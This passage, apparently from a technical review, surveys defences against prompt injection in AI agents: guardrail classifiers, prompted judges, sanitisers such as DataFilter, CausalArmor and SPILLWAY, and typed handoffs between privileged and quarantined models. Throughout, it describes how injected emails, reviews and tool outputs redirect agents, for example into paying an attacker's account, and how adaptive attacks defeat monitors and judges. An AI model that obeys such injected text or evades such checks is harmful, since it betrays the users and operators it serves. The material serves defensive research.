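In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether guardrails block harmless prompts because they contain words that are common in attacks. They took 113 such prompts and compared how often guardrails blocked them with and without those words. Removing the words lowered the block rate from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI v2 and from 11.5% to 1.7% for Prompt Guard 2. The rate for Lakera Guard, a commercial product, fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so most of its false alarms on these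 prompts had some other cause. Lakera Guard blocked only 9.1% of ordinary safe prompts, but those were different prompts, so removing the words is the fairer test.

A guardrail that relies on vocabulary may block a customer's request that a shop ignore an earlier email, because attacks use similar wording. It may also pass an attack like the one on ChatGPT that OpenAI described, which arrived by email and resembled ordinary office correspondence.

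### Prompted judges against small classifiers

A language model that can reason about the purpose of a text ought to do better. Le and colleagues, at Singapore's government technology agency, tested this on 929 prompts. Of these, 770 were harmless messages to public-service chatbots, including some forceful instructions that resemble attacks, and 159 were attacks that the researchers generated automatically. The models acting as judges had to set aside any fictional or academic framing, categorise the request, assess its potential harm and criticise their own draft verdict before giving a final one.

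The counts below follow from the precision and recall figures that Le and colleagues published, with the threshold at 0.5.

| Guardrail | Attacks caught (of 159) | False alarms (of 770) | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 25 | 37 | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI | 63 | 133 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, a specialised safety model | 117 | 15 | 0.53 |
| Judge using Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 138 | 30 | 1.52 |
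| Judge using GPT-5.1 | 125 | 3 | 4.04 |

The judges did far better than the small classifiers, and Singapore now uses the Gemini judge to protect public-service chatbots. About 82% of the prompts this judge flagged were attacks, but attacks made up 17% of the test set. If attacks made up 0.1% of real traffic and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

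Liu found the opposite ranking. Two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters caught 55% to 57% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 54% to 78% of those in τ-bench. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender each caught more on both benchmarks. The studies are compatible because Liu used smaller models, asked them a simpler question and gave them tool output instead of chat messages. Le and colleagues also didn't test the two detectors that did best in Liu's study. Judges can clearly beat older classifiers on chat messages, but nobody has shown that they beat the best new classifiers on tool output.

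A judge's results also depend on what the developer asks it. Liu asked about unwanted actions, and on BIPIA one judge caught 61% to 69% of attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the agent answered the user's own question. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA data, caught 93% of injections containing an unrelated, harmless task, but no other detector or judge caught more than 39% of them.

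Adding more judges helped little. Le and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best possible score. The best single judge scored 0.880, the best pair 0.896 and the best three 0.901. Every group of four scored lower than the best group of three drawn from it.

### The judge's own exposure

A prompted judge or watchdog model must read the text it judges, and like the main model, it has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Whoever wrote the text can therefore try to influence the verdict, for instance by addressing the judge directly.

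An attacker can also influence small classifiers, because their scores depend on the text, but they output only a score. A judge model that explains its verdict also writes new text, and the attacker can influence both the verdict and the explanation.

Several studies have measured this kind of influence on judges that grade the quality of answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a vulnerability of 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, when the material contained a note addressed to the evaluator. Fake citations, which give no instruction, changed about 30% of verdicts for every text-generating judge in the study, including a version of Opus that reasoned before answering. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) ran 200 trials on each of several judges and also found them susceptible. It distinguishes attacks that command the judge from attacks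 that shift its verdict through content and context. It notes that filters can recognise the commands by their typical wording, but the content attacks need a different kind of check.

There is much less direct evidence about judges that look for injections. Liu acknowledges not testing the two security judges against attackers who adapt to them. Le and colleagues generated their attacks against the chatbots behind the guardrail, not against the guardrail itself. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) says that prompt injections can trick judges into favourable verdicts, but it cites other researchers for this and doesn't test it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an attack optimised against judges. Three methods of detecting the injected text missed between 40% and 100% of cases. Security judges probably share the weakness, but how badly it affects current ones is unknown.

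Exposure to injections also doesn't make a judge model useless. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 decisions by the model that scored its experiment, since injections might have corrupted that model. Agreement between humans and the model, corrected for chance, was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Those injections targeted a different model, though, so the check is weaker evidence about text written to fool the judge.

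A monitor's explanation is a separate problem because it can repeat the injected instruction, as it does in *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026). Before an agent acts, AgentWatcher finds the passages of outside text that most influenced the proposed action. A monitor model then compares those passages with the user's task, the action and a list of written rules. If it flags an injection, it gives its reasoning and quotes the injected instruction, which Wang and colleagues trained it to reproduce accurately.

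The quotation would be very useful to a human investigator. But if another language model reads the report, perhaps one that sorts security alerts, it receives the attacker's words from a trusted security tool, even when the watchdog works perfectly. The report should therefore carry the same untrusted label as the text it quotes. A developer could have ordinary code pass on only "yes" or "no", which removes the attacker's words and leaves only the implicit flow through the verdict.

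### Injections that succeed and injections that fail

A detection rate normally counts all injections equally, including those that the main model would have ignored. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separated the injections that succeeded from those that failed. They gave 2,000 injected prompts to each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Qwen's response did what the attacker wanted in 800 cases, and Gemma's did in 569. Gupta and Tembey then tested five detection methods that read the main model's internal activity, comparing the successful and failed attacks separately with the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

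AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. PIShield, which learns to recognise whether an injection is present, had an AUROC of 0.898 on attacks that failed against Qwen and 0.637 on those that succeeded. On Gemma, the figures were 0.980 and 0.821. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, did better on the successful attacks. On Qwen, it scored 0.949 on those and 0.691 on the failed ones.

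Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a detector to recognise and for the main model to reject, while a subtler one may go undetected and still change the response. Differences in wording or attack type could also explain the pattern, particularly because the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked. All five methods need access to the main model's internals, so the results may not apply to guardrails that read only text.

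If they do carry over, a guardrail with a good detection rate could still have a serious weakness. Suppose that of the 100 injections in the email example, 80 would have failed anyway and 20 would have worked. A guardrail that catches all 80 of the first group and ten of the second has a detection rate of 90%, but it stops only half of the injections that would have worked.

### Detectors as one layer of defence

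Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often than fixed benchmarks suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences of several kinds. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Detectors are still worth having. Small ones take a fraction of a second, need no change to the main model, and stop many attacks by people who haven't studied them. When Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it cut the success rate of the benchmark's standard attacks from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. Each AgentWatcher check takes about eight seconds, so they recommend running it only before risky actions.

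PIGuard also did well in that comparison, with attack success of 6% to 8% and 71% of tasks completed. This is hard to reconcile with Liu's finding that it would stop 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks. The two studies ran PIGuard with different software, and the format of the text strongly affected Liu's own results. These factors may explain the discrepancy, but neither paper establishes the cause. Developers are better off measuring false alarms on their own system's data than trusting either number.

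Detectors can also catch attacks that information-flow rules allow. Wang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends an email to the right person, as the user asked, but with a phishing advertisement in the body. A rule about who may receive which data would not block the message, but a monitor that scans the body might.

Liu describes a detector as a filter to use alongside system-level defences, not in place of them. Akinrele and Gowda say that a guardrail that does well on standard injections may still need further controls.

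How much each layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. If a guardrail misses 10% of injections and the main model obeys 2% of injections, the combined success rate is 0.2% only if the injections the guardrail misses are no more persuasive than the others. Gupta and Tembey's results for PIShield suggest that they are more persuasive, since the main model tended to obey the attacks that PIShield was worst at ranking. A fixed limit on refunds doesn't have this problem, because it applies however persuasive the email was.

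## Experiments on models that remove instructions from content

A guardrail that blocks a complaint also blocks useful details such as the order number and the description of the damage. A sanitiser is meant to delete only the attack and pass on the rest. It can fail by leaving in some of the attack or by deleting something the main model needed. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* treats avoiding these two failures as separate goals, safety and utility, and assumes that nothing in the text marks where an injection begins.

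### Deciding what to delete

Injections usually tell the model to do something, so the simplest rule would be to delete every imperative sentence. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early filter that in effect learned this rule. No attack on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against it, but it also removed many imperatives that belonged in the data. For example, one AgentDojo email is a to-do list for the week, and a user who asks about it needs those instructions.

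According to *PARSE* (2026), CommandSans classifies individual tokens so that it can remove instructions aimed at AI systems and keep those meant for human readers. *PARSE* hypothesizes, but does not show, that such a classifier might wrongly delete the "shall" clauses of legal documents.

PromptArmor asks a general-purpose language model whether a document contains an injection and, if so, to repeat it. Ordinary code then deletes whatever closely matches the model's answer, so the main model reads the rest in its original wording. Soft Instruction Control, as described in *No More, No Less* (2026), has a model rewrite every tool output to remove instructions. The system first adds a harmless test instruction to the output. If that instruction survives the rewriting, the system stops, on the assumption that an attacker has compromised the rewriter. Otherwise, a detector checks the rewritten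 text. A rewriter that deletes the test instruction may still miss a subtler one.

DataFilter, the finished system from Wang and colleagues, compares the text with the user's request and removes instructions unrelated to that request. This works better for an assistant summarizing a web page than for the shop in the support-email example. The shop's standing task is to handle complaints, which are themselves requests from strangers, and a dishonest refund request is as relevant to that task as an honest one.

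Rewriting alone doesn't remove an instruction, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, including any instructions in it. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrasing on attacks and tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them. Paraphrasing the untrusted input lowered the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 41.9%, but raised the rate for two of the five models.

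### How DataFilter learns to delete

DataFilter is a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned to copy a document while leaving out injections. It takes two inputs, the user's request and the untrusted data. During training, it tries to minimize

loss = −log *p*(clean data | request, untrusted data)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct clean copy.

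Wang and colleagues built the examples from Alpaca, a public collection of tasks for training language models. They used about 19,000 tasks that came with some data, such as a passage to summarize. They simulated an injection by inserting the instruction and data from another task into the passage. The correct output was the original passage. They made three injected versions of each task, using different styles of attack, and kept one version with no injection so that the filter would also learn to leave clean data alone.

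Early versions of the filter deleted an injection and then invented an ending for the document, because language models learn to continue text. Wang and colleagues therefore cut many training passages short before adding the injection, which taught the filter to stop where the real data stopped. They also placed the injection at the start in 20% of cases, at the end in 20%, and somewhere in between in 60%.

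The filter was tested on three benchmarks with GPT-4o as the main model. The table shows the success rate of the most effective attack on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | No defence | PromptArmor | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 42.5% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| InjecAgent | 38.6% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| SEP | 35.9% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Average | 39.0% | 5.9% | 2.2% |

Wang and colleagues summarize this as a fall from over 40% to about 2%, although the GPT-4o figures start slightly lower. When there was no attack, the filter reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 81.4% to 79.4% and barely changed scores on a test of general instruction-following. The average loss was about 1%. PromptArmor's was 4.1%, because it sometimes deleted harmless content.

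The comparison may be unfair to PromptArmor. Its developers had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt it and changed its prompt. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4.1 as the detector, the system missed 0.13% of injections and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean data. With the older GPT-3.5, it missed 15.74% of injections. A sanitiser that relies on a general-purpose model can therefore perform much better or worse when the developer changes that model.

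DataFilter's main advantages are that it handled attacks it had not seen in training and that, by the paper's estimate, it adds less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 to each AgentDojo task. It works poorly when the user's request is very long, so developers may have to extract a short version for it.

### The attacks DataFilter left out

The main results exclude optimization-based attacks, in which software uses the model's internal calculations to search for effective injections. Wang and colleagues argue that such attacks are hard to carry out against commercial models, whose internals are secret. They did test injections that people wrote specifically to fool the filter, and at most 1.0% succeeded.

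They also report results for an automated attack in which a language model repeatedly revises injections with full knowledge of the defence. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter, 93% against PromptArmor, and 100% with no defence. In the published failures, the filter had treated an injection as a necessary part of the user's task.

DataFilter's attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore about 1% or 83%, depending on the attacker. Wang and colleagues call the automated attacker an unrealistic worst case, and most spammers won't put in that much effort. But the lower figure is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a determined attacker, who can download it and test messages on it.

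### JSON before and after cleaning

Tools often return JSON, and a filter that rewrites a whole JSON object may drop a bracket or quotation mark, leaving an object that programs can't read. DataFilter avoids this by first parsing the object with ordinary code. The model then filters each field name and value separately, including those in nested objects, and the code puts the results back into the original structure. The disadvantage is that the model processes each value without the fields around it.

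The rebuilt object is valid JSON because ordinary code assembled it. It would be equally valid if the filter had missed every injection.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, use JSON differently. Their tool-output firewall is a general-purpose model that receives the user's task and a tool's output. They instruct it to remove any injection and return three fields. For the shop's email, the result might be:

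```json
{
  "reasoning": "The message is an ordinary complaint, so nothing was removed.",
  "was_safe": true,
  "sanitized_output": "The kettle arrived cracked. Please refund order 48213."
}
```

This is a JSON wrapper around untrusted prose. The middle field can only be true or false, so a stranger who influences it controls one bit. The last field, which the main model receives, can hold the entire email, and a program that checks the format will accept whatever sentences it contains. The explanation in the first field carries the same risk as a watchdog's report if another model reads it.

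### The firewall's results and the benchmarks behind them

On standard tests with GPT-4o as the main model, the firewall cut attack success from 57.7% to zero on AgentDojo, from 56.1% to zero on τ-bench, and from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent's basic attacks. In a separate count, it missed 0.47% of attacks and raised no false alarms. Bhagwatkar and colleagues gave it the same instructions on every benchmark, so they hadn't tuned it to any of them.

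Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks were too easy. One of the four, Agent Security Bench, forces the attacker's tools into the agent's toolset and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When they let an undefended agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, so most of the original successes had come from the benchmark's design. This makes the firewall's 16.3% attack success rate on the uncorrected version hard to interpret. They attribute those remaining successes to tools that did nothing harmful, but the abstract's claim of perfect security on all four benchmarks is too strong. Agents could also get a perfect utility score on Agent Security Bench by calling every available tool, and InjecAgent doesn't measure utility.

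Some AgentDojo injections replace information that the task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed this and some overly strict scoring rules, an undefended agent completed 72.2% of tasks under one attack, up from 60.9%.

The corrections change how useful the firewall looks. In the main comparison on the original AgentDojo, the firewall raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 50.0% to 69.2%. On the corrected version, with a different attack, the share was 72.2% without the firewall and 72.6% with it. When there was no attack, the share fell from 82.0% without the firewall to 67.1% with it. Results varied considerably between runs, and when the researchers examined nine tasks that had become less reliable, they attributed the drop to deleted content in only two. The firewall still stopped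 nearly every attack, but its effect on task completion in ordinary use is uncertain.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then designed a harder test using AgentDojo's Slack tasks. It started with standard attacks, moved on to more deceptive ones if those failed, and finally had a language model that knew about the defence revise its attacks ten times. Attacks succeeded in 30.0% of attempts against the firewall and 75.5% against PromptArmor. The first two stages alone defeated the firewall in 12.5% of cases. They suggest that the firewall did better because it rewrites the output instead of searching for a suspicious passage to delete. That is plausible, but the poor results for paraphrasing show that rewriting helps only if the model recognizes what to leave out.

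### Reasoning that survives the cleaning

All these sanitisers clean tool outputs, but many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning stays in the conversation. If an agent reads an injection before a sanitiser removes it, the agent may already have repeated the attacker's claim in its own words.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, encountered this problem because their system cleans content only when an agent is about to do something consequential, such as send a message or pay someone. Cleaning everything is slow and sometimes deletes useful information. CausalArmor instead measures how much each piece of the conversation contributed to the proposed action:

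influence of *X* = [log P(action | everything) − log P(action | everything except *X*)] ÷ length of the action

By default, CausalArmor flags any outside content that has more influence on a proposed action than the user's request does. If a proposed payment has a probability of 0.5 with a letter in the conversation and 0.005 without it, the letter's influence, before dividing by length, is log 100, or about 4.6. If removing the user's request lowers the probability only to 0.4, the request's influence is about 0.2. A language model then sanitises the flagged content, given both the request and the proposed action. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so a smaller open model estimates them.

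In one test, a user asked a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions. The notice announced a rent increase, but an attacker had added a false reason to make another payment. The sanitiser removed the injection, but the agent still reasoned that the payment was necessary, looked up the details and sent the money to the attacker's account.

CausalArmor replaces all the reasoning the agent wrote after the flagged content with a short notice that it has been removed. The agent then has to plan again from the user's request and the cleaned content. In the landlord test, it then looked for the scheduled rent payment, as the user wanted. Averaged over all the models and attacks in the study, attack success was 1.75% without this step and 0.29% with it. The agents also completed slightly more ordinary tasks with this step. However, developers may lose a record of why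 an agent acted as it did unless they store the original reasoning elsewhere.

Under information-flow labels, the agent's reasoning would have stayed untrusted after the sanitiser cleaned the letter, and so would anything else the agent had written in the meantime, such as a draft email or a stored summary.

Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance of an attack succeeding:

chance of success ≤ *T* × *M* × e^−(β + γ)

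Here *T* is the number of steps, *M* is the number of harmful actions available, β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action once the outside content is removed, and γ measures how much the cleaned content adds to that preference. With ten steps, five harmful actions and β + γ = 8, the limit is about 1.7%. The proof assumes that γ is positive, which means that the sanitiser has already worked, so it can't show that a particular sanitiser works.

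### SPILLWAY and the record of raw results

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses a sanitiser but does not rely on it to stop attacks. The sanitiser uses fixed rules, with no language model, to find imitation conversation markers, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that someone's payment details have changed. SPILLWAY replaces matching passages with a placeholder and keeps a copy of any text removed by the rules that target instructions.

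Before any of this rewriting, SPILLWAY makes a separate record from the raw tool results. The record includes addresses and account numbers from fields reserved for them, such as the sender of an email or the recipient of a past payment, but not those from free text, such as the body of an email. When the agent tries to send something, ordinary code generally allows it only if the user named the destination, or if the destination is in the record and doesn't also appear in free text. SPILLWAY has to make the record first because an address from the sender field and one from the body can look identical once the tool result has become text in a prompt.

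The check also refuses some legitimate actions, such as sending a report to an address in the user's meeting notes. A language-model judge reviews many of these refusals and can reverse them. In one test without the sanitiser, the judge approved a payment to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. With the sanitiser on, the account number was in the removed text, and SPILLWAY never sends the judge refusals involving destinations found there. The removed text, which other sanitisers discard, is therefore useful as evidence.

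Lim and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo's standard attack. None of the 2,847 attempts sent anything to an attacker, compared with an average success rate of 30.5% for undefended agents. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 54.0% to 52.2%. In a test on one model, the destination check stopped every attack without the sanitiser or the judge. The sanitiser mainly raised task completion under attack, by about 10 percentage points on the Slack and travel tasks, because an agent that never reads an injection doesn't waste time trying to follow it.

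The sanitiser's own accuracy is harder to judge because one of its rules matches the template of the standard attack. SPILLWAY failed on two (1.4%) of 144 attacks that had been optimized against another defence and were not used to write the rules.

SPILLWAY's guarantee also assumes that attackers can write only free text, but a stranger who emails the shop also controls the sender field. Lim and colleagues tried 126 cases in which the attacker was the sender. Only one attack worked even on an undefended agent. SPILLWAY stopped it, but one case is too few to show whether SPILLWAY reliably stops such attackers. They also state that the check doesn't cover false or malicious content sent to a legitimate recipient.

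### Comparing the four designs

The table compares results on AgentDojo unless otherwise noted. The first figure in each pair is without the defence and the second is with it.

| Design | Main model | Standard attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | GPT-4o | 42.5% → 1.2% | 81.4% → 79.4% | 83% |
| Tool-output firewall | GPT-4o | 57.7% → 0.0% | 83.0% → 74.1% | 30.0%, Slack tasks only |
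| CausalArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 3.7%, on DoomArena with Gemini 3 Pro |
| SPILLWAY | Average of three smaller models | 30.5% → 0.0% | 54.0% → 52.2% | 0.6%, with GPT-4o-mini |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the designs because the tests differed. The attackers who faced DataFilter and the firewall knew about the defences and revised their attacks to beat them. On DoomArena, the attacker adapts to the conversation between the user and the agent. Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY by replaying attacks that other researchers' software had already written, and didn't let that software learn from SPILLWAY's responses. SPILLWAY's rate also counts only actions aimed at a destination the user never named.

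The standard attacks have become a weak test of defences because they can fail even against an unprotected model. Kim and colleagues found that they succeeded against an unprotected Claude 4 Sonnet 2.3% of the time, about the same as their average success rate against GPT-4o protected by DataFilter. A newly written attack succeeded against the same Claude model 19.0% of the time. Models may have learned to recognise the standard attacks in training, so a low success rate with a sanitiser in place isn't necessarily due to the sanitiser.

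SPILLWAY's design is the most convincing of the four for controlling where money and messages go, because its main protection doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. It is much less useful to a shop whose main problem is strangers making false claims.

### A residual rate of 2%

Suppose the shop's sanitiser leaves attackers with a 2% success rate. Of 5,000 malicious emails, about 100 would work, although an employee who tries only a few attacks will probably conclude that the system is safe. An attacker who makes 35 independent attempts has a better than even chance of at least one success.

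The 2% success rate applies only to malicious emails. If 100 of the shop's 100,000 emails carry injections, about two will succeed. That may be acceptable for a tool that issues $30 refunds, but not for one that can expose the customer database, because two leaks could ruin the business.

A benchmark's success rate is an average over many different attacks, so repeated attempts are rarely independent. A rate of 2% could mean that every attack works one time in 50, or that two attacks in 100 work every time. In the second case, resending a failed email won't help, but either of the two working attacks will also work against other companies with the same sanitiser. Persistence helps attackers even against the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker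 could make 150 queries and 66% at the largest query budget.

Lim and colleagues measured zero successes in 2,847 attempts, which they calculate is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.1%, at 95% confidence. For their smallest group, with 105 attempts, the upper limit is 2.8%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones they tested.

### Influence that attack success doesn't count

In these studies, an attack counts as successful only if the main model does what the attacker wanted. The success rate therefore excludes injections that the sanitiser missed but the main model ignored, and there may be many of these. On one type of attack in the SEP benchmark, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 3.6% when PromptArmor protected GPT-4o and 58.5% when it protected the weaker Llama 3.1. The injection must have survived cleaning in at least 58.5% of the Llama cases. If PromptArmor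 cleaned the text about equally well for both models, most of the text that GPT-4o received also still contained an injection. A developer who saw only the GPT-4o result would greatly overestimate the sanitiser, and might later connect its output to a cheaper model that follows the injections GPT-4o ignored.

Attack success also excludes changes other than the attacker's chosen action. If a stranger's wording makes the shop's sanitiser omit the sentence admitting that the kettle was dropped, or describe a scratch as serious damage, benchmarks built around unauthorized tool calls won't detect it.

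Measuring influence directly would mean comparing a sanitiser's output for pairs of documents that differ only in added hostile text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues made a related comparison, measuring the firewall's uncertainty about its own output on clean and injected material. The scores were almost identical, at 0.318 and 0.321. This doesn't rule out influence, because the firewall's uncertainty could stay the same even when it passes on a distorted summary.

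## Structured output and what each type of JSON field can carry

The sanitisers in those experiments return text, so any injection they miss can reach the main model. Developers can prevent this by having the sanitiser return only numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list. An outsider may still influence those values, and the damage depends on what the system does with them.

### What a schema check covers

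A schema check will accept an instruction in the shop's summary or in the tool-output firewall's cleaned text, because both fields allow free text.

Field names can carry text too. The shop's schema fixes them in advance, but some developers let a model make them up, for example to record whatever faults customers mention:

```json
{
  "faults": {
    "cracked_body": true,
    "missing_lid": false
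  }
}
```

Every value in this object is true or false, but the model also wrote the field names "cracked_body" and "missing_lid", and it could have written a sentence in their place. DataFilter cleans field names as well as values, but a schema that lists the permitted names and rejects all others is more reliable.

JSON also allows extra spaces, fields in any order, and several ways of writing the same number. An outsider could in theory influence these details, so ordinary code should parse the object and rewrite it in a standard form before the main model reads it.

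### Capacity in bits

The most that an outsider can convey through a field depends on how many different values the schema permits:

capacity = log₂(number of permitted values)

| Field | Permitted values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 bits |
| Whole number from 0 to 10 | 11 | about 3.5 bits |
| Order number of up to five digits | 100,000 | about 16.6 bits |
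| 200 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,300 bits |

The total in the last row is based on the 95 printable characters of plain English text, so each character can carry about 6.6 bits. Allowing accented letters and emoji would raise the total.

A JSON object's capacity is the sum of its fields' capacities. The shop's category, order number and summary can together carry about 1,330 bits, more than 98% of them in the summary. The 200-character summary can hold roughly 35 English words, which is plenty for an instruction. If the shop replaced the summary with a true-or-false field for whether the customer wants a refund, the object could carry only about 21 bits.

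These figures are upper limits, since an attacker may not be able to make the sanitiser produce every permitted value. They also depend on the schema setting a limit. A whole number with no maximum can have any number of digits, and one with 400 digits can carry slightly more than the shop's summary. A list of 200 numbers from 0 to 94 can carry exactly as much as 200 printable characters, because each number can stand for one character. A capable model might decode a message from either, although neither contains any text.

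Short strings are harder to judge. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a proposal by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues for coding agents that need outside documentation. A quarantined model would convert the documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, and the coding agent would read only the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion if the format is strict enough. Willison doubts that 30 characters is short enough, because a function's name could suggest a destructive command. If names may contain letters, digits and underscores, 30 characters can carry nearly 180 bits, about 60 times as much as the shop's category field.

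### Type-directed privilege separation

In the strictest systems with a privileged and a quarantined model, the privileged model never reads anything that the quarantined model writes. This protects the privileged model from injections, but it also means the model can't make decisions based on the content of an email or web page. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes software bugs. Anyone can file a bug report, so the report is untrusted, but an agent that can't read it has to guess what is wrong among perhaps thousands of files.

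Their solution lets the quarantined model return four types of data:

- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- true or false
- a choice from a fixed list, which programmers call an enum

The developer writes the options on the list and checks beforehand that they are safe. Jacob and colleagues argue that none of the four types can express an attacker's own command, because a command needs free text. The quarantined model may return several values at once, in an object or an array (a list of values), as long as every value has one of these types. Arrays must also have a small maximum length, so that an attacker can't encode a message in a long series of values.

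Jacob and colleagues call the returned object a handoff and enforce its schema with the structured-output feature that most AI companies offer. Data can flow to the quarantined model without restriction, since that model does not control which actions the agent takes.

The method was tested on three agents. The first shops for a user in a simulated online store with about 1.2 million products. The quarantined model reads each customer review separately and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The main model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews, but none of the reviewers' words.

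The median also limits how much one dishonest reviewer can change the score. If five reviews score 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the median is 8. Changing the 9 to a 0 lowers the median only to 7, whereas the average would fall from 7.8 to 6. Someone who controls most of the reviews can still set the median.

The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model converts the other person's replies into a list of suggested times chosen from a fixed set of slots. The main model compares the list with the user's calendar, and a separate model drafts the reply without ever seeing the emails.

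The third agent fixes bugs, and its handoff is the most elaborate. The quarantined model reads the bug report and explores the code, then chooses one of 52 bug categories and one of three difficulty levels. For each suspicious region of code, it also gives a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as a test that covers the faulty behaviour. A planning model uses the handoff and a clean copy of the code to write three possible plans. Another model, which has seen the bug report, picks the best plan but returns only its number. The main model then works from the handoff and the chosen plan.

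| Agent | Model | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% → 0.0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Meeting scheduling | GPT-4o | 63.0% → 0.0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% → 0.0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The first figure in each pair is for an ordinary agent and the second for one with typed handoffs. The shopping and scheduling agents lost nothing, because scores and time slots contain nearly everything those tasks need. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successful fixes, which Jacob and colleagues say is because the report's wording matters. They point out that 45.0% is close to what an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, achieved without any defence. A developer who already has the newer model would still lose a lot of performance.

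Each agent faced one fixed injection, so the zeros alone are weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. The argument about types is more persuasive because it applies to any wording, but it covers only injected instructions. Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that merely give the model false information, and they acknowledge that an attacker could fill a handoff with misleading values.

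This exclusion matters in all three cases. The injection in the shopping test targeted the agent's navigation, not the two scores. The scheduling test counted a leak only if a marker from the user's private event descriptions appeared in an email, so it ignored that someone who keeps rejecting the proposed times will gradually learn when the user is free.

Jacob and colleagues also describe the bug-fixing agent's final code as guaranteed to be safe. The code is safe from commands in the report, but a deliberately false report could still direct the agent to a working security check and classify it as a logic error. Under the labelling rules described earlier, the plan and the code based on it would both remain untrusted.

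### Typed questions about web pages

A fixed handoff requires the developer to know in advance what the main model will need. Jacob and colleagues found this difficult for the bug-fixing agent and had to test many versions. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) instead let the main model choose the questions as it works.

Their system covers every untrusted part of a web page, such as a comment or review, with a labelled placeholder. If the agent needs to know something about a hidden comment, it sends the quarantined model a question and specifies the type of answer. The permitted types are the same four, plus dates. Numbers must have a minimum and maximum, which prevents the 400-digit answer. The quarantined model writes out its reasoning first, but ordinary code discards the reasoning and passes on the answer only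 if it fits the type.

Letting the agent choose its own questions creates a new way for text to get through. The agent could ask for a hidden name one letter at a time and reassemble it. Nikolić and colleagues tell the agent not to do this and set hard limits of five questions about each hidden element and ten options per multiple-choice question. Five such questions can convey at most about 17 bits.

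On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks with the system as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test on the software-development site GitLab, strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent, 8% against an agent given a written warning, and never against the masked version. When the researchers deliberately left one untrusted part of the page visible, attacks succeeded 6% of the time.

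Some tasks need free text. Agents declared four of 41 kinds of GitLab task impossible because those tasks required names, email addresses or the contents of files. Nikolić and colleagues therefore added an option for the quarantined model to return a string if the user reads and approves it first. This restored the agents' full performance, but it makes the user responsible for spotting a malicious string.

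### Datatype gating and who checks the type

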